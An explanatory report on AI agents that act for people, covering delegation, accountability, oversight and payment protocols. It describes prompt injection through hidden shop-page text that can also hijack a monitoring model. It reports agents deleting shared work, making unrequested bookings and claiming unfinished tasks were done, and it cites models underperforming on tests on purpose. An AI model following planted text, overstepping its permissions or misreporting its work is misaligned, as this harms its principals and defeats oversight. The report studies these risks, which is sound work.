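# AI agents that act for people and with each other, and who is accountable for them

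## What an AI agent acting for a person is and how it differs from earlier digital actors

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by running a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Without the loop, it can only describe the trains to Lyon to someone who asks about them, whereas an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy the ticket.

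People and companies already use AI agents to write code, answer customers, sort documents, book travel and shop. Lawyers and economists use the word "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. They have long studied this relationship because principals and agents often want different things, but the agents they studied were people or organisations made up of people. If a purchasing manager spent a firm's money on the wrong machine, the firm could ask him why, dismiss him or sue him. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, it is likely to give a made-up reason when asked, and dismissal or a lawsuit means nothing to it. Someone else has to answer for what it does, and it is often unclear who.

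### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman types, "Order a replacement water filter for our fridge, under $40 in total, here by Friday." Software passes this to the model, along with a description of the tools it may use: a web search, a browser, her email and a stored card. The model writes that the first step is to find the fridge's model number, then writes a request to search her email for the receipt. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software reads the request, runs the search and adds the receipt to the model's next input.

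The model requests a web search, gets five listings back, opens the cheapest and puts the filter in the cart. The checkout page shows $43 with shipping. That is over the limit, so on the next turn the model tries the second listing, where the total is $36 and the filter would arrive on Thursday. The software stops the loop and shows the woman the order, and the agent pays after she taps "approve".

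*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides such a system into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It converts the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and can stop for approval, as it did at the checkout. The scaffold is additional software that supplies particular tools and memory, in this case the browser and the email search. "Planning" here means producing output that we would call a plan if a person had written it, and Reid and colleagues say explicitly that they do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

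No programmer wrote this sequence of steps in advance or foresaw the $43. The loop is useful because it lets the agent recover from a dead end, but the agent may do so in a way the woman would have ruled out if she had thought of it, such as buying a twelve-month filter subscription whose first delivery costs $36. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal intended and how the agent interpreted the instruction. Programmers have some protection against this gap because they can run tests that reveal many errors immediately. A shopping agent has no such test to show that a filter will not fit the fridge. Reid and colleagues say that agents struggle most where these quick checks are missing, and that models also tend to fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their own confidence.

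Definitions of an agent differ. Reid and colleagues apply a yes-or-no test, under which a system without the loop is not an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, uses a scale instead. A system is more "agentic" the more complex its goals and surroundings, the better it adapts to surprises, and the less supervision it needs. The broadest definition is in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the DRCF, the forum in which Britain's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators coordinate their work. It includes systems with no language model, such as recommender systems, provided the service takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. The narrow definition, a language model in a loop, fits the shopping case best. But a scale is still useful within that definition,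 because deleting the approval step would make the filter agent much more autonomous without changing the model.

### The parties, and three words for responsibility

Even a $36 purchase involves several parties. The woman is the principal, and the agent's mandate is what she has authorised it to do, and within what limits. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent or its model; often one company makes the model and another makes the product around it. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. If the woman installed the agent on her own laptop and connected her email and card, she is also the deployer. The counterparty is the person, company or agent that her agent deals with, here the shop.

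Shavit and colleagues imagined a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer of the model could have made it more reliable. The company running the product could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have declined to give the agent purchasing authority, and the airline could have demanded a human's consent. Each of them can blame another, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome. The example is exaggerated, but all four excuses also apply to the unwanted filter subscription.

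A stranger can also give an agent instructions. Say a shop's page contains text, white on a white background, telling AI assistants to add a $30 warranty to every order. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The attack works because the woman's request and the shop's page both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which instructions have her authority. Setting a second model to watch the first is an incomplete defence because, as Shavit and colleagues pointed out, the planted text may hijack the monitor as well, and then nobody learns of the attack.

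If the warranty goes through, the woman may want three separate things: to know what happened, to get her money back, and to have somebody answer for it. Attribution means finding which agent, and which principal behind it, caused an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. A complete log might record the exact step at which the agent accepted the warranty without establishing who owes her $30. Or the shop might refund her out of goodwill, without admitting liability, and nobody would look for the cause.

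Shavit and colleagues put attribution first because people who expect others to trace a harm to them have a reason to prevent it. They also want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

### What earlier digital actors had in common with agents

Software has acted in people's names for decades, and companies have for centuries, which raises the question of what is new about AI agents.

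| Actor | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | How fast it acts | Whether its identity lasts | Whether a penalty can deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The account holder | The account holder, click by click | Human pace | Usually, until someone closes it | Yes, through the holder, who can lose access |
| Scripted bot | Its operator | The programmer, in advance | Machine speed | Only if the operator keeps the same account or address | No, only its operator |
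| Trading algorithm | The trading firm | The program, within a strategy the firm designed | Often fractions of a second | Yes, through the firm that runs it | No, only the firm |
| Software agent of the 1990s | The user, within a narrow task | Mostly the designer's rules | Machine speed | Often, as a program that ran continuously | No, only its user or maker |
| Company | Owners and directors | Managers and staff | Mostly human pace | Yes, often for decades | Yes, it has assets and staff with something to lose |
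| AI agent | The principal, in ordinary language | The model, while the task is running | Often seconds a step, with many copies at once | Often only for one task | No, only the people and companies behind it |

Nearly every entry in the bottom row has a precedent in the rows above. Trading algorithms are much faster than AI agents, which have to generate text before each action, and a fine deters a scripted bot no more than it deters an AI agent. AI agents differ from these earlier actors mainly in who chooses the steps. Ordinarily, a person clicks to trigger each action of a user account, and a person wrote the line of code behind each action of a scripted bot. When the filter agent left the first shop, a model had produced that step from a one-sentence request.

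Of the earlier digital actors, the software agents of the 1990s came nearest in ambition to today's AI agents. Researchers described them as programs that run persistently, decide for themselves when to act, react to their surroundings and communicate with other agents, a description that could also be used to market an AI agent today. Shopping bots of this type did well at comparing prices for CDs and books, where one copy is as good as another. But these earlier agents depended much more than today's on what their designers had anticipated. A language model can read a shop's page, including the small print, even if nobody prepared the page for it, so a user can give it a larger and vaguer task.

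An agent's speed matters because it is combined with this freedom. A trading algorithm is also fast, but it follows a strategy that its firm could test beforehand. An agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at the same moment, so the woman has agreed to the terms before she reads them. The British regulators in the DRCF warn that users may find it hard to follow what an agent is doing at this speed.

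Companies are the most useful comparison when considering how to penalize AI agents. Like an agent, a company chooses its own steps toward goals that others set, and it cannot be imprisoned. Fines still work fairly well on companies because companies last, own assets and employ people who want to keep their jobs. An agent may exist only for the few minutes it takes to make a purchase. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not work as deterrents.

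Agents could be designed to persist, with a long memory, a standing account and a good reputation to lose, and Reid and colleagues discuss agents that accumulate resources and reputation over time. But the prospect of losing these things deters an agent only if it changes the model's behaviour. The provider can change that behaviour through training, and the deployer can do so through instructions or tighter permissions, so a penalty has to give one of them a reason to act.

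Reid and colleagues say that an identifiable party should answer for each agent, just as managers answer for the people in their teams. The DRCF regulators take a similar view of organisations in Britain, which remain just as responsible for complying with the law when an agent acts with some autonomy. This is clear enough for a bank but less helpful when the principal is a private person using a free app.

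### Why copies fail together

Agents can also be more alike than human staff. If a firm hires a thousand buyers, they will have different habits, and most of them will not make the same mistake on the same morning. A provider can run a thousand agents from one specification, meaning the same model, harness and standing instructions. Each running copy, or instance, has its own task and context, but a flaw in the specification is present in all of them.

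When copies of an agent make the same mistake at the same time, the harm is harder to handle than if the same average number of errors occurred independently. Suppose a thousand shoppers each have an agent with a 1% chance, on any given day, of ordering the wrong item. If the errors are independent, about ten shoppers a day get the wrong item, and the chance that thirty or more do is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that every copy orders the wrong item when shops use a certain checkout layout, and that there is a 1% chance each day that the shops switch to it. On most days nobody gets the wrong item, but on about one day in a hundred all thousand shoppers do. The average is still ten a day, but a refund desk that can handle ten complaints every day may be unable to handle a thousand at once. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, since users' requests and histories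 differ. A successful prompt injection brings them closer to the second, because text that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

Mixing models from different makers helps only somewhat, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time.

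Consumer shopping by agents is already fairly concentrated. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts agents' purchases at shops using the fraud-prevention company's network, attributes 53% of agent-placed orders in the week of 23 November 2026 to one product, Meta's personal agent Muse. A flaw in Muse could therefore affect more than half of the agents' orders on that network, while shoppers and shops would experience it as thousands of separate accidents.

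### Who can set rules for two agents that meet

How much anyone can do about such a failure depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents dealing with each other.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents. For example, a firm's stock agent detects that filters are running low and passes an order to the firm's purchasing agent. The firm chose both agents and can read their logs and switch them off. Errors may still spread from one agent to the other, but the firm has the authority to fix them.

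Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed or that a go-between has set. The purchasing agent might deal with suppliers' agents on a marketplace whose operator keeps shared records and can admit or suspend members. Each firm still controls its own agent but cannot inspect or correct the others. The suppliers' agents also work for principals who want a higher price, so trust between the firms depends on the operator.

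Open environments have no common authority. The woman's agent finds a shop that neither she nor anyone she trusts has heard of, and a sales agent answers. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as untrusted and checking or containing each interaction. Participants can improve safety by voluntarily adopting shared standards, including ways for an agent to prove its identity and its authority to pay, but nobody can compel a stranger to adopt them.

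Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters one of the wider settings by choosing to operate there. But they also warn that a firm may believe it is serving human customers when some of those customers have sent agents. Such a firm is dealing with a counterparty agent that it does not govern, without having chosen to. The Forter data suggest that this is now usual in online shopping. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agent-placed orders on Forter's network went through the shops' normal pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. In the week of 7 September, before Forter had detected Muse, the figure was 15%, and most agents bought through special checkout channels that shops had opened for them.

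### How far deployment has gone

The three settings sort risks but give little indication of how many agents are in each. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about how agents were being used in mid-2026, and found two dominant patterns. Inside firms, agents wrote code, did research and organised calendars, mostly where a person or a test could check the output. When agents dealt with customers, firms confined them to narrow jobs such as extracting data from submitted documents or using a handbook to answer queries.

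Firms rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. The main exception was programming, where tools start several helper agents and divide a task among them. Colleagues' agents might also meet by chance in a shared document or calendar. When firms chained agents together for customers, often only one was active at a time. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, so they include no percentages. But the DRCF regulators had formed a similar impression in March. They thought most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

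Consumers have been less cautious than firms. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can set to work on open-ended requests, and a similar system called Hermes leave many decisions to the model. A private user needs no approval from a risk department and may never have considered the risk. Reid and colleagues already saw such agents starting to appear as "users" of firms' services. Then in September, Meta introduced Muse, which is free. The period from Black Friday to Cyber Monday gave a first idea of what consumers would let agents buy.

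Orders placed by AI agents grew enormously but were still a tiny share of the total. Forter counted 197 times as many over the long weekend as in the 2025 peak season, but a multiple that large mostly reflects how few there were before, and Forter does not give agents' share of all orders. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That equals 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe had processed over the same days in 2025. If agents' orders through Stripe averaged the $218 that Forter found on its own network, $20 million comes to roughly 92,000 orders.

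Stripe may have missed some agent orders, since an agent that types a card number into a normal checkout page can be hard to tell from a person. Even if it missed nine in ten, agents' share would be about half a percent. Stripe's head of economic research called this a three-month-old technology and said people who try it seem to come back.

Much larger figures are reported for "AI shopping", but they don't measure purchases made by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, and that such visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. Adobe counted people who clicked a link in a chatbot or AI browser, so its figures are good evidence that shoppers take advice from AI, but not that they let it pay for them.

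The surveys fit this reading. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, citing distrust and a wish to keep gifts personal.

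## How people hand tasks and decisions to agents

To hand a task to an agent, the principal has to work out what she wants, put it into words, decide what the agent may use, choose which actions need her approval, and judge the report she gets back. The specification-execution gap can arise at each of these steps, and closing it at one often doesn't help at the next.

Users' complaints give a good picture of how people hand tasks and decisions to agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. The percentages below are shares of these complaints, not of tasks, and many of the posters were programmers. The percentages are also a poor guide to how common each failure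 is, because a survey of 73 experienced users in the same study found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many users had met it.

### From wish to report

People often find out what they want only when they see the options. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats this as a problem that comes before any misunderstanding between principal and agent, since people who have not worked out their goals cannot pass them on. An agent can help by asking questions, as in the intake interviews for Project Deal, a trial market. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Answering questions takes time, but users seem to mind more when an agent acts without asking. On Reddit, complaints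 that an agent took a consequential step without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one.

The user then gives the agent an instruction, which always leaves something out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

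More detail would have helped in both cases. But an instruction that covers every situation in advance may take as long to write as the task takes to do, and *Aligned with Whom?* argues that delegation only succeeds if the agent has some discretion. Agents also don't reliably follow explicit instructions. Of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues counted, 13% were about an agent ignoring one.

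Permissions also limit what the agent may do, and unlike the instruction, they don't depend on how the model interprets them. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. His instruction was clear enough, but the assistant was able to book as well as search. Vogel, who heads the AI governance group EqualAI, wants permissions to fit the task, so that an assistant with access to an inbox cannot automatically send emails from it. Payment systems can write such limits into a signed mandate.

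Many people loosen their agents' permissions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule that in effect lets the agent run any command.

Once an agent is running, it may depart from a plan the user approved (11.5% of complaints) or keep going without making progress (15.4%, the largest share). When it stops, it may report actions it never took (a tenth of complaints). One user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unfinished after reporting that all were done.

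*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) proposes that separate software, never the agent itself, should decide whether a task is complete. The software would require evidence, such as a shop's order confirmation for a purchase. This would catch a missing order, but many failures leave no such trace. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 people who answered questions about leaks of private information said they had experienced one, but others may have had leaks without noticing.

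### The principal-agent problem when the agent is software

Economists count the cost of checking and correcting an agent's work as an agency cost. Agency costs arise from the principal-agent problem, in which an agent has aims of its own and knows things that the principal doesn't. For example, a purchasing manager may favour the supplier who takes him to lunch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account of agency costs to AI agents. That account divides the costs into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the residual loss, which is the value still lost because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have.

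*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats an AI agent as having no interests of its own. This removes the classic source of conflict between principal and agent, but agency costs remain for two reasons. First, nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, such as claims on a vendor's page that she would have dismissed.

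This changes which remedies work. A firm might stop its manager from spending its money on lunches by paying him a share of the savings. Rewarding a model more strongly for closed tickets during training would make the ticket problem worse, because the agent is already pursuing the stated objective too literally. The principal has to improve the objective, check the result or narrow what the agent can do instead.

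It is also a simplification to say that agents have no interests. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), says that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", but it also cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being evaluated. The agent is also trained by its provider, whose interests can differ from the user's, just as a manager's can differ from a firm's.

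People who give an agent wider permissions spend less on checking its work and accept more losses from mistakes they don't catch. Suppose an office uses an agent to order printer paper 50 times a year. Checking each order takes three minutes, or two and a half hours a year, which costs $100 at $40 an hour. If the agent gets one order in 50 wrong and each mistake costs $30 to fix, the office loses $30 a year without checks, so checking would cost more than it saves even if it caught every mistake.

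### Which tasks to hand over

That calculation is easy because every quantity in it is small and known. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Five of them account for most of the difference between ordering paper and making a decision that few parents would leave to software.

| Feature | What it measures | Reordering printer paper | Choosing a child's school |
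|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How hard and costly it is to check the result | Anyone can read the label on the box | Parents may need years to judge, and never see how the other school would have turned out |
| Reversibility | How far the effects can be undone | The office can return the box | A child can change schools, but at a price, and a missed deadline may be final |
| Criticality | How much the task matters and how bad a failure would be | An afternoon without printing | Years of the child's education and friendships |
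| Subjectivity | Whether success is a matter of preference or of fact | The paper fits the printer or it doesn't | Depends on what the family values |
| Contextuality | How much background the agent needs, and how sensitive it is | The paper size and the usual supplier | The child's health, the family's finances and plans |

All five features favour handing over the paper order and keeping the school decision. For many tasks, some features favour delegation and others don't. An email to a client is easy to check before it goes out but impossible to recall afterwards, so it makes sense for the agent to draft it and a person to send it. A logo is largely a matter of taste but harmless to redo, so the agent can produce twenty and let the principal choose.

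Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects can be reversed. For high-stakes tasks, they want permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. They also recommend splitting a task until someone can check each part. When parents are choosing a school, the agent could collect application deadlines, travel times and published exam results, which the parents can verify. The parents would choose the school and approve the application before it goes out. The framework is a proposal, and it has no formula for weighing one feature against another.

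The features describe what can go wrong more than what an agent is worth. Stackpole's *Agentic AI, explained* summarises research by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi of MIT, who expect people to use agents either to make better decisions than they could alone, or to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. The paper order is an example of the second use. Choosing a school could be an example of the first, because an agent can read every inspection report for forty schools, which a parent with a job can't do. But the agent also needs the family's private information to give good advice, so the use with the greatest benefit also exposes the family most.

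### Experiments with people and agents

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI. In most, the AI advised and a person chose. Only a small subset gave the AI any structured authority to decide, so the experiments provide less evidence about delegation than their number suggests.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an arrangement closer to a shared job. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work either with another person or with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could write text, pick or generate images and send messages, but only people could submit an ad.

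People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people paired with another person, but their teams made fewer ads, about 5.8 per team compared with 7.7, judging by the totals. Nobody worked without a partner, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have made. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher than the text from human pairs, and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or reading time.

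Having an AI partner changed how people worked more than it changed the results. People working with an AI sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer text edits than people in human pairs, and they left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so newer agents may no longer have its weakness in images. With a more capable agent, people would probably shift further from writing to giving directions.

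Supervisors also have to take over from struggling agents, which may be harder than giving them directions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, using customer service at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao. In August 2024 Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent that answered their standard enquiries while they handled the rest themselves. Another 345 workers answered all their enquiries without the agent.

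Chats that the agent could handle became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but ratings for these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats that the supervising workers handled themselves, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare.

The effect of a takeover depended on when and why it happened. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a human had handled throughout. When monitoring software called in a worker because the agent could not handle a request, ratings did not fall. When it called one in because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, ratings were 0.52 points lower. The researchers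 attribute these differences to timing. That is plausible, but the takeovers were not randomly assigned, and frustrated customers may already have had worse problems.

### Why approval can become a formality

The Taobao workers had about three chats open at once on average. Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to the number of agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number depends on the task. For example, if each agent requests approval once a minute and a proper check takes 20 seconds, three agents take up all of a person's time. Adding a fourth means that either the agents wait or the checks get shorter.

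The evidence suggests that people's checks on agents get shorter. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. This figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read.

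To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. A separate model that automatically examines each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

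Anthropic sells this automated check as part of Claude Code, where it is called auto mode and has been the default for most individual and team subscribers since August. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Low stakes don't so easily explain the decline during the session, although paid testers may tire faster than people working on their own projects. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

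Some people stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

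That reading is reasonable, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes. Someone who approves every action can refuse one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Watching also suits programming better than shopping. A coding agent may work for several minutes on files that the user can restore, whereas a payment goes through before anyone can stop it.

When approval becomes a formality, the person who gives it can be worse off than if no approval were required. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human without meaningful control is kept in the process only to absorb the liability. A worker who clicks "approve" 400 times a day may be in this position.

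### The dispute over full autonomy

People may be poor checkers, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against removing them. The paper, by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In the middle, the model chooses tools and decides which step to take, but only from functions that people have written. At the highest, it writes and runs its own new code, beyond any constraints set in advance.

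Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater agent autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as helpfulness, grow. But errors compound over many steps, and actions that are safe one at a time can be harmful in combination. As long as developers control which code an agent can run, they can block dangerous actions. An agent that writes its own code may find ways to act that developers never thought of, and could override human control altogether. As a precedent, the researchers cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify such risks.

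The case against having people approve each step is mostly about time. A woman who has to approve every search and click an agent makes to buy a $36 water filter might as well buy it herself. *Work Agents* (2026) counts the effort of specifying, supervising, correcting and integrating an agent's work as part of its cost, and warns that human decisions may become a bottleneck. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) says this already happens when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues complained that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the work.

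These positions conflict less than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, but they don't ask for a human to approve every act. An agent that can buy only paper, from one supplier, for up to $60 a month, needs no approvals and is still far below their highest level of autonomy. Their argument rests on a review of research and product claims rather than measured rates of harm, so it can't establish how much risk each increase in autonomy adds.

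Whether software may approve an agent's actions is harder to settle. Auto mode still checks each action, but the checker is another model, which can make the same mistakes as the agent. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checking model had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent, so the specification-execution gap was present in the safeguard too. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

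People can review only so many actions carefully, so they should focus on those where review does the most good. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If that share held for an agent that takes 500 actions, and only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would have four requests to review, which is few enough to read properly. However, a model produced the estimate by classifying actions one at a time, and reversible mistakes can also do damage if nobody notices them. Even with auto mode on, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

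Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For a shopping agent, that could mean giving it a prepaid card with $40 on it.

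## How an agent proves whom it acts for and pays

A prepaid card caps what a shopping agent can lose, but the shop learns almost nothing from it about who is buying. A merchant that receives an order from software would like to know whether the visitor is an agent, which agent it is, whom it acts for, what that person has allowed it to do, and whether the permission still holds. Merchants rarely had to ask these questions when people placed their own orders, because the person ordering usually owned both the account and the card.

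Most shops still aren't told directly whom an agent acts for. Most agents on Forter's network use the normal order pages, so the shop sees a name, an address and a card number and has to guess the rest. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards such as passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he says two questions remain unresolved when an agent starts a transaction: who is really on the other end, and how anyone would confirm it.

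### Access to tools and to other agents

The agent that buys the water filter needs permission before it reaches a checkout, because it first has to search the woman's email for the receipt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives services a common way to describe their tools to agents. The email service describes its search function, including the input it takes and the results it returns, and the harness passes this description to the model. Without a common format, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service.

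An agent needs permission to use a tool as well as a description of it. The web has long used delegated credentials to grant such permission. The woman logs in on her email provider's own page, so the agent never learns her password, and agrees that the agent may read her messages. The provider then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works much like a hotel key card. The token gives access only to what she agreed to, expires on a set date, and can be cancelled without changing her password.

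*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending this method so that a service can tell the agent from the user. The design links three tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records that the user has delegated authority to the agent within stated limits. A service that receives all three can log an action as "agent X, for user Y". If the agent uses a saved password instead, the log shows only the user, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the user or the agent acted. South and colleagues also want software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules a computer can enforce. Users would then not have to work through a page of settings, but the translation is one more place where the specification-execution gap can arise.

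Suppose the shop also has a sales agent. The two agents can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents from different makers. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and which login methods it accepts. The woman's agent reads the shop agent's card, asks for a filter that fits her fridge and gets a structured reply. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions or memory to the other.

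However, an Agent Card is a self-description. The encrypted connection shows which web domain the card came from, which is useful if the domain belongs to a well-known retailer, but it doesn't show whether an unknown company called Genuine Fridge Filters has delivered filters to customers before.

### What a digital signature proves

Tokens work well when the same service issues and checks them. But a purchase involves at least a shop, a payment company and a bank, which share no login system and may later disagree about what happened. Digital signatures suit purchases because anyone can check one without asking the signer.

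The woman's phone holds a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. The phone uses the private key to compute a signature for a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, and the check fails if somebody changes even one character, such as turning $36 into $86.

Payment protocols combine signatures with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a document. If the shop's record and the bank's record contain the same hash, they refer to the same order, even if the bank's record doesn't list the items.

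A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that the woman read the text, or even that the key is hers. The shop needs a party it trusts, such as her bank, to confirm whose key it is.

### The mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which anyone can adopt, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups continue to develop it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A language model may search, choose and fill the cart, but conventional code must do all the checking. The screen where the user consents, which the protocol calls a trusted surface, must not use a language model.

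AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification itself, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A Payment Mandate covers the money. The shop's payment processor checks it, as does the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the card details. Each mandate can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase still to come, or closed, meaning that it authorises one particular purchase. (Articles about the first version call the records for these two stages "intent" and "cart" mandates.)

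If the woman is there to approve the final cart, she signs the closed mandates herself and needs no open ones. If she wants the agent to buy while she is at work, she signs open mandates in the morning. The agent later signs the closed ones with a key of its own, which the open mandates name so that no other agent can use them. In the second case, the purchase of her filter leaves these records:

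| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The woman, or the agent's provider for her | The acceptable filters and shops, the agent's public key, an expiry time | The shop |
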